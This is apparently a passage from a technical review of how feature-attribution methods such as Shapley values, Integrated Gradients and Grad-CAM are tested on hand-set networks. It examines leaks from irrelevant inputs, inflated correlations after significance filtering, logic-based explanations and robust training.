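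Disconnecting x3 makes the test easy, because most methods give a score of 0 to an input that feeds into nothing. A harder version keeps x3 connected and averages f(x1, x2, x3) and f(x1, x2, −x3). At valid inputs, the average always includes both values of x3, so the leak disappears there. But the internal units still respond to x3, and the output can still depend on x3 between the valid values. Network C depends on x3 only through its square, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and Integrated Gradients still gives x3 a score of −0.40.

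An evaluator could help locate the cause of the strange scores on the ANDOR networks by comparing a method's scores on the original network, the version with x3 connected and the version with x3 disconnected. Scores that disappear once the leak at valid inputs is removed came from that leak, while scores that persist until x3 is disconnected came from the network's behaviour between valid inputs or in its interior. No experiment described here has made this comparison.

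### Whether hand-set networks are a fair test

Most of these constructions are open to the objection that nobody would use such networks. Brandt and colleagues say they gave up realism to have a known reference, and Zhang and colleagues admit that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. A method may therefore fail on these networks because of a peculiarity that training would never produce.

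Saturated LSTM units are one candidate, and the image networks also have unusual properties. In the logic units that Brandt and colleagues use, the sum before clipping is exactly 0 or exactly 1 for most combinations of true and false inputs. For instance, an OR with one true input gives a sum of exactly 1. The clipped function has a kink at these values, so its slope is undefined there and the gradient depends on a software convention. Trained weights almost never produce a sum exactly at a kink.

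AttributionLab's colour detectors are extremely steep. On the straight line from the background (20, 20, 20) to the colour (255, 127, 0), the detector for that colour stays at 0 for more than 99.7% of the way and then rises to 1. Approximating Integrated Gradients by sampling the midpoint of each of 50 equal steps would miss this rise and give the pixel a score of 0. The exact integral would give the right score, so the error would come from the approximation.

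Zhang and colleagues reply that scoring methods are usually claimed to work on any network of a given kind. They call a method faithful for a class of networks if it reaches a minimum score on every member of the class. A single network on which the method falls short refutes the claim, however unusual that network is, although passing on one network proves little. Schwenke and Atzmueller similarly insisted that scoring methods should work on networks that are not robust.

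As logic this is sound, but it answers a question that few users ask. A developer who wants to know whether to trust a heatmap for a trained network needs to know how often the method fails on networks like that one, and a single counterexample gives no estimate. Integrated Gradients and occlusion appear in all four of the main studies with constructed networks, and their results vary a great deal:

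| Network | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hao: LSTMs | Fully as expected on the counting task only | Not fully as expected on any task |
| Zhang and colleagues: colour counter | Passes with the true background as baseline, fails with black | Passes with the true background as baseline, fails with black |
| Brandt and colleagues: logic on images | Precision 0.94 and recall 0.90 for helpful pixels | Precision 0.14 and recall 0.73 for helpful pixels |
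| Rao and colleagues: disconnected photographs | Nearly perfect | Good |

Some of this variation comes from how each study scores the methods. Occlusion covers a patch at a time, which hardly matters when the test only checks which photograph received the relevance, but probably makes it less precise when the reference consists of single pixels. A ranking of methods on one constructed network is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another, or on a trained network.

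Failures with a known mechanism transfer better to trained networks. In the network that Brandt and colleagues built by hand, Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a concept in the image, including copies at positions that the later layers ignore. The same error appeared on the trained networks in DiFull, where Grad-CAM marked both photographs of a class. In both cases, Grad-CAM weights whole maps of internal activity without separating out the positions that the output uses. Hand-set weights did not cause the error, since it also occurred with trained ones. Zhang and colleagues sought similar confirmation by running their methods on a trained VGG16. The heatmaps showed the same patterns, such as DeepSHAP's mixed signs on neighbouring pixels, but the researchers could judge the heatmaps only by eye.

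Requiring a method to work on any network also assumes agreement about what the scores should be. The alarm's power scores 17/64 under one definition and 0 under another, and changing the weights can't show which is right. But every definition discussed here gives 0 to an input with no path to the output, so Grad-CAM or RISE is wrong when it gives such an input a nonzero score, whether the weights were trained or set by a designer.

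## Whether residual correlations matter when predictions are correct

Schwenke and Atzmueller asked for zero-error networks because the scores of irrelevant inputs correlated with those of relevant ones, and they suspect a leak caused this. Whether a leak would produce the correlations they found and whether it matters are separate questions.

### Leaks without correlations and correlations without leaks

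Network A outputs OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3 and has a leak of 0.6. Its exact Shapley value for x3 is 0.3·x3 in every row, while the value for x1 depends only on x1 and x2. These inputs are independent on the complete table, so the correlation between the two scores is exactly zero.

Shapley values correlate only if the effect of x3 depends on the relevant inputs. In a network with the output OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x1·x3, the leak is again 0.6 and every decision is right, but x3's effect reverses when x1 flips. The Shapley calculation divides the last term equally between x1 and x3, which adds 0.15·x1·x3 to each of their scores, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.26.

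No leak of 0.6 can produce a higher correlation between these two scores, provided that the output averages to the correct label over the two values of x3. To see why, split the score of x1 into a part u that does not involve x3 and a part w that does. Every term in the score of x3 changes sign with x3, so it averages out against u, and only w can produce a correlation:

$$|\text{correlation}| \le \frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2 + \|w\|^2}}$$

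The double bars denote the root mean square over all rows. For OR, ‖u‖ is 0.56. The Shapley calculation divides each joint effect among at least two inputs, so ‖w‖ is at most a quarter of the leak. A leak of 0.6 therefore allows a correlation of at most 0.26, and a leak of 0.1 at most 0.04. Small leaks at valid inputs cannot explain high correlations between exact Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients has no such limit, because it also uses points between valid inputs. Suppose the last term of network C shrinks from 0.6(1 − x3²)·x1 to 0.001(1 − x3²)·x1. The network still has no leak at valid inputs, and with a zero baseline the score of x3 is only about −0.0007·x1. But that score's correlation with the score of x1 is −0.89, nearly as strong as the −0.96 for the original network C.

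Internal units can produce a correlation between the scores of x1 and x3 even when the output does not depend on x3. For example, we can add two units that both compute max(0, x1 + x3) to the formula 1 − max(0, −x1 − x2), with output weights of 0.3 and −0.3, so that they cancel in the output. The version of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions keeps the first unit and drops the second. It gives x1 and x3 equal positive scores when both are 1 and gives both zero in all other rows, so the correlation between their scores is exactly 1.

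These examples fit the pattern in the ANDOR experiments, where backpropagation-based methods had the highest correlations. They also mean that a high correlation is poor evidence of a leak at valid inputs.

### How much correlation chance would produce

Some of the reported correlations may be due to chance. Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged only the statistically significant ones. Researchers usually call a correlation significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that unrelated quantities would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The 2025 paper gives the threshold as 0.5 in three places. This may be a misprint, because half of all unrelated pairs would pass that threshold, and the paper describes the number of significant cases as "quite low". The published code should show which threshold the experiments used.

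On small datasets, either threshold inflates the average. If two sets of scores are unrelated, their correlation over N rows varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1). A tenth of the 256 rows in the smallest of the original tasks is about 26, which makes the standard deviation 0.2. The filter then discards the correlations nearest zero. The average size of those that remain is approximately

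$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}} \cdot \frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

where c is the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area beyond it. For p < 0.5 the cut-off is 0.67, and the second fraction is 0.318/0.25, or 1.27. Unrelated scores that pass this filter therefore have an average correlation of about 0.25 in size. For p < 0.05 the second fraction is 2.34, and the average rises to 0.47.

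| Rows | Average size after a filter of p < 0.5 | Average size after a filter of p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 819 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 13,107 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last two lines match the held-out fifths of the larger original datasets. The twelve simpler datasets are even smaller than the first line suggests. If they also have two irrelevant inputs, each has 64 rows, and a tenth of those is about six. The normal approximation is too rough for six rows, so I used the exact formula for normally distributed scores, which gives averages of 0.58 and 0.88. Training more networks would not lower these averages, because sizes are never negative and so cannot cancel each other out.

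Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that selecting significant results exaggerates the size of an effect on average, and that the relative exaggeration is greatest when the true effect is small compared with the noise. By their formula, with 26 rows and p < 0.05, significant correlations would average 0.48 in size when the true correlation is 0.1, barely above the 0.47 average for unrelated scores. Reporting every correlation would avoid the selection.

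Chance would contribute at most about 0.02 on 13,107 rows, so high correlations there need another explanation. The calculation also assumes that Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged the absolute values of the correlations. If they kept the signs, positive and negative chance correlations would mostly cancel, and a high average would be hard to attribute to chance even for small datasets.

### Scores that have to add up

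Another possible cause is how a method makes its scores add up to a required total that depends on the output. Suppose a method makes every Shapley value for the exact OR function 1% too small, then divides the missing amount equally among the three inputs to correct the total. The score of x3 is never larger than 0.005, but it rises and falls with the output, as does the score of x1. Their correlation is 0.78, although the function ignores x3. Exact Shapley values meet the same requirement without this problem, so the correlation comes from how the method corrects its errors.

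A fixed total has the opposite effect, because one score can rise only if others fall. If n scores always add up to the same number and are otherwise interchangeable, each pair has a correlation of −1/(n − 1), or −0.14 for eight inputs.

Random differences between networks also affect the scores. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with chance events in training, such as the random starting weights. Scores from Integrated Gradients, SHAP and other popular methods varied too. An evaluator could therefore train several networks on the same rows from different starting weights and compare the correlations. A correlation that changes sign between networks probably comes from chance in training, while one that persists points to the method, the data or the network's design.

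### The same leak under two questions

Even a real leak may not matter to someone who wants to understand a decision. If changing the irrelevant inputs can never move the output across the threshold, those inputs do not affect which class the network chooses. A doctor who asks why a network diagnosed diabetes gains little from learning that an irrelevant measurement moved the output from 2.9 to 3.1. On this view, the relevant inputs should still score highest, as Schwenke and Atzmueller expect whenever the decisions are right.

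But scoring methods receive the network's output, not its decision, and a faithful score for the output has to include the leak. In network A, the exact Shapley value of x3 is 0.30. A test that counts this score as a mistake favours methods that hide small effects, and small effects can add up. Suppose a network adds 0.04 times each of 20 irrelevant inputs to the exact OR function. Every decision is still correct, and the Shapley value of each irrelevant input has a magnitude of only 0.04. Together, however, these inputs can move the output from 1.8 to 0.2, and a method that scored each of them zero would miss this effect entirely.

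The assumptions behind the ANDOR tests do not settle what the scores should explain. Under one assumption, a higher score means more relevance in the model's "local classification process", which suggests that the scores should explain the decision. Under another, the ranking should not depend on independent inputs "that do not contribute to the output". If a network has a leak, an irrelevant input does contribute to the output, so the second assumption, read literally, does not apply to that input.

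### How small a leak must be to preserve the ranking

The two sides disagree partly about whether a leak that is too small to change a decision is also too small to change the ranking. For some networks, exact Shapley values give a definite answer. Suppose that n inputs feed an OR gate, and that the network adds a leak from one irrelevant input x:

$$f = \mathrm{OR}(x_1, \dots, x_n) + c\,x$$

The labels are −1 and 1, and all combinations of inputs are equally common. Every decision is right as long as c is between 0 and 1.

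Now take a row in which all n relevant inputs are true. Only one of the 2ⁿ settings of these inputs makes the OR false, so its average value is 1 − 2^(1−n). Its value in this row is 1, which leaves 2^(1−n) for the n inputs to share equally. The score of x is c in size. The relevant inputs rank first only if

$$c < \frac{2^{1-n}}{n}$$

The next table gives this threshold, along with the corresponding one for an AND gate whose inputs are all true:

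| Relevant inputs | OR: leak coefficient must be below | AND: leak coefficient must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The threshold of 0.25 for two inputs is higher than the 0.125 in the earlier section on blame because the 0.125 allowed for network errors that also lower the relevant inputs' scores.

A leak can be harmless for prediction and still determine the ranking. With four relevant inputs and c = 0.1, the output of the OR network is always on the correct side of zero by at least 0.9. But if the evaluator ignores the signs of the scores, x outranks every true input whenever three or four of the relevant inputs are true. This happens in 5 of the 16 settings, so the exact method fails in 31% of rows.

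OR is so vulnerable because its true inputs are redundant. When there are many, each adds almost nothing to what the others already guarantee, so each receives a small score. An AND gate that is true needs all its inputs, so each receives a larger score. If simple leaks like these were the main cause of the ANDOR failures, one might expect more failures on redundant information than on complementary information, but most methods showed the reverse. This is only a weak argument against leaks, because a method has to rank more inputs correctly when the information is complementary, and the gates in most of the tasks feed into another gate.

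The threshold also depends on the shape of the output. The network x1 + x2 + 1 makes the same decisions as OR but does not return the labels exactly. Its Shapley values for x1 and x2 are always 1 or −1, so after adding c·x3 the relevant inputs rank first for every c below 1, which is the same range in which the decisions stay correct. An output closer to the labels can therefore make the ranking more sensitive to a leak. Reducing the error helps only if the leak shrinks enough to offset this added sensitivity.

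### Scoring the decision

An evaluator who cares only about decisions can apply the scoring method to the decision itself. For network A, the decision is 1 when the output is positive and −1 otherwise, which is exactly OR. At (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values of the first two inputs stay at 0.25, and that of the third falls from 0.30 to 0.

A proof in *The Explanation Game* shows why the zero is exact. To score x3, the Shapley calculation compares pairs of composite inputs that differ only in x3. Each composite input takes some values from the row being explained and the rest from a reference row. If the scored function never depends on x3, every difference is zero, whatever the reference row. A leak makes the output depend on x3, but it makes the decision depend on x3 only if it is large enough to change a class.

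*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) describes a more general version of this choice, in which a similarity test determines whether a change in the output is large enough to count. For classifiers, a change counts only if it alters the predicted class. An evaluator could also choose a numerical tolerance. On network A, the leak of 0.6 would count with a tolerance of 0.5 but not with a tolerance of 0.7.

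Gradient methods cannot use the decision in this form, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump from −1 to 1. Integrated Gradients would add up zeros and miss the change. Replacing the jump with a very steep curve gives usable gradients, but x3 still does not get a score of zero. If network A uses the formula for OR with the product x1·x2, the path from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1) crosses the threshold at about (−0.34, −0.34, −0.34). Integrated Gradients divides the whole change of 2 according to the slopes at that point, giving about 0.82 each to x1 and x2 and 0.37 to x3. The score for x3 is not zero because x3 can still affect the decision at invalid points like this one.

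Scoring the decision also discards the margin. A network that outputs 0.01 and one that outputs 3 get the same scores if their decisions agree on every row, although a much smaller change in output would flip the first network's decision. Shapley values for decisions can still mislead, since *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* uses counterexamples that return only 0 or 1.

### Explanations with a guarantee

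Logic-based explanations identify which inputs are enough to guarantee the decision, without using numerical scores. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* had already suggested that such explanations may be necessary. The minimal sets that Huang and Marques-Silva used in their case against Shapley values are logic-based explanations called abductive explanations. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines a version for neural networks in which the guarantee must hold for all values of the other inputs within their allowed ranges.

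For network A at (1, 1, 1), x1 alone is an abductive explanation, and so is x2 alone. When x1 and x2 are both −1, the only abductive explanation contains both. x3 never appears, because the leak cannot change a decision. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change could alter the class. At (1, 1, 1), that set consists of x1 and x2. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), an input appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation.

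The allowed ranges are intervals, so the guarantee can also cover points between valid inputs. This avoids a problem with the gradient methods. Networks B and C both depend on x3 between valid inputs, and Integrated Gradients gave x3 a non-zero score in each. But x3 belongs to no abductive explanation for any of the eight valid rows in either network, even if the free inputs can take any value from −1 to 1. The output may change near those rows, but it does not cross the threshold as long as the inputs in the explanation stay fixed.

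*Slice and Explain* (2026) finds an explanation by fixing every input and then considering them one at a time. It drops an input if a solver shows that the remaining fixed values still guarantee the class. At (1, 1, 1), considering x1 first leaves x2 as the explanation, while considering x2 first leaves x1. Listing every explanation avoids this dependence on order but takes longer.

Abductive explanations closely resemble the minimal sets in the ANDOR experiments, but the ANDOR definition keeps only the sets with the fewest inputs, whereas an abductive explanation can be any set from which no input can be removed. An evaluator can compute both from the network's own decisions. If the network is right on every valid input, its decisions match the labels, so the network and the task have the same minimal sets. Perfect accuracy is therefore enough to make the two references equal, and the network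 does not need zero error.

The sets can also produce a ranking. A group of inputs has the value 1 if fixing it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, and the Shapley formula turns these values into a score for each input. In an OR gate with n true inputs, each true input gets 1/n, and the irrelevant input gets 0 for any leak coefficient below 1. In the silent alarm from the previous section, the power got the largest Shapley value. Here each passed check gets 1/3 and the power gets 0, as critics of that earlier result wanted.

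The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A computer can try every combination for the ANDOR tables, but *FAME* (2026) describes the heavy computation needed for exact reasoning as a major hurdle for large networks. It presents what it calls the first abstract formal explanations for a ResNet, a common image-recognition design, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods become impractical. "Abstract" here means that the procedure uses bounds on the network's behaviour instead of exact values. Such bounds preserve the guarantee but may be too loose to show that an input can be dropped, even when an exact method would drop it.

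A guarantee about the decision is also unsuitable for some purposes. A bank may want to know whether its network responds to an applicant's gender at all, even if that response has not yet changed a decision. An abductive explanation would hide such a response.

### Reporting the leak and the margin

A simpler remedy is to keep the scores for the output and print two more numbers beside them. For network A at (1, 1, 1), the display could show that x3 has a score of 0.30, that changing it moves the output by 0.6, and that the output is 1.3 above the threshold. The reader can then see that x3 affects the output, but that changing x3 alone cannot change the decision.

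The ratio of leak to margin, here 46%, is more useful than the leak itself for comparing networks, because rescaling the whole output changes the leak but not the ratio. But the ratio does not predict the ranking. In the OR network with four true inputs and c = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.2/0.9, or 22%, and the irrelevant input still ranks first.

Testing one input at a time can also miss errors. If a network adds 0.3 times each of four irrelevant inputs to the exact OR function, its output is 2.2 when all six inputs are 1. Changing one irrelevant input lowers the output only to 1.6, but changing all four lowers it to −0.2, which gives the wrong class. A complete table reveals this error because it includes the row with all four changes. On ordinary data, an evaluator would have to change groups of inputs as well.

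### Training networks to be robust

A developer can try to remove the leak instead of changing the explanation. Schwenke and Atzmueller mention an argument for robust training from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), which describes a similar leakage of information. In 2024, Schwenke and Atzmueller disagreed with that paper about the cause and called the effect a form of encoding inside the model.

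Robust training exposes a network to the worst small change in each example. The linear network from the section on training shows how this can act on a leak. That network learned OR from seven of the eight rows, and its leak settled at 1.10 because one row had lost its partner. Suppose that during training an adversary may move every input by up to ε. The worst movement lowers each margin by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + |w_3|)$$

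Training therefore gains something from shrinking w3, and the pull does not weaken as w3 approaches zero. Repeating the earlier calculation with this term gives the final leak:

| Largest movement ε | Final leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0 |

The leak disappears once ε reaches 2/7, or about 0.29, but once ε reaches 0.5, no linear network can classify every moved row correctly. More flexible networks can still do so at larger ε, because the moved versions of a true row and a false row do not meet until ε reaches 1. In the ANDOR tasks with four input values, ε has to stay below a third for any network, because neighbouring values such as −0.333 and 0.333 can have opposite meanings and lie only 0.667 apart.

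Deeper networks may behave differently. Robust decisions also do not prove that a leak is gone. Network A gives the right class for every x3 between −1 and 1, so it would pass a test of robustness against x3 while still having its leak. Someone who has to explain an existing network usually cannot retrain it first. Robust training is more attractive for an evaluator who only needs clean test networks, because it also constrains the output near valid inputs, which squared error on the table does not.

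### Leaks that matter outside an evaluation

A leak that never changes a decision on valid inputs can change one when the inputs shift. Network A is always right when x3 is −1 or 1, but it makes mistakes once x3 goes above about 3.3 or below about −3.3. If a hospital adopts new software that records a missing x3 as 99, the leak adds 29.7 to the output, and every patient whose x3 is missing gets the positive class.

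A network with zero error on the valid inputs can still fail when x3 goes outside its valid range. Network C has no squared error and no leak at valid inputs, yet it fails at a smaller x3 than network A does. At x1 = x2 = 1, its output turns negative once x3 exceeds about 1.63. A network with no connection from x3 would be safe at any value of x3, as would one that rejects inputs outside the valid range.

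A clinic may also change how it uses the output. If it finds that network A raises too many alarms and moves the threshold from 0 to 1, the positive cases with an output of 1.3 are still classified as positive, but those with 0.7 are not. The supposedly irrelevant x3 then determines which of these patients receive treatment. Even without a threshold, x3 affects who is treated first if the clinic ranks patients by output and starts with the highest.
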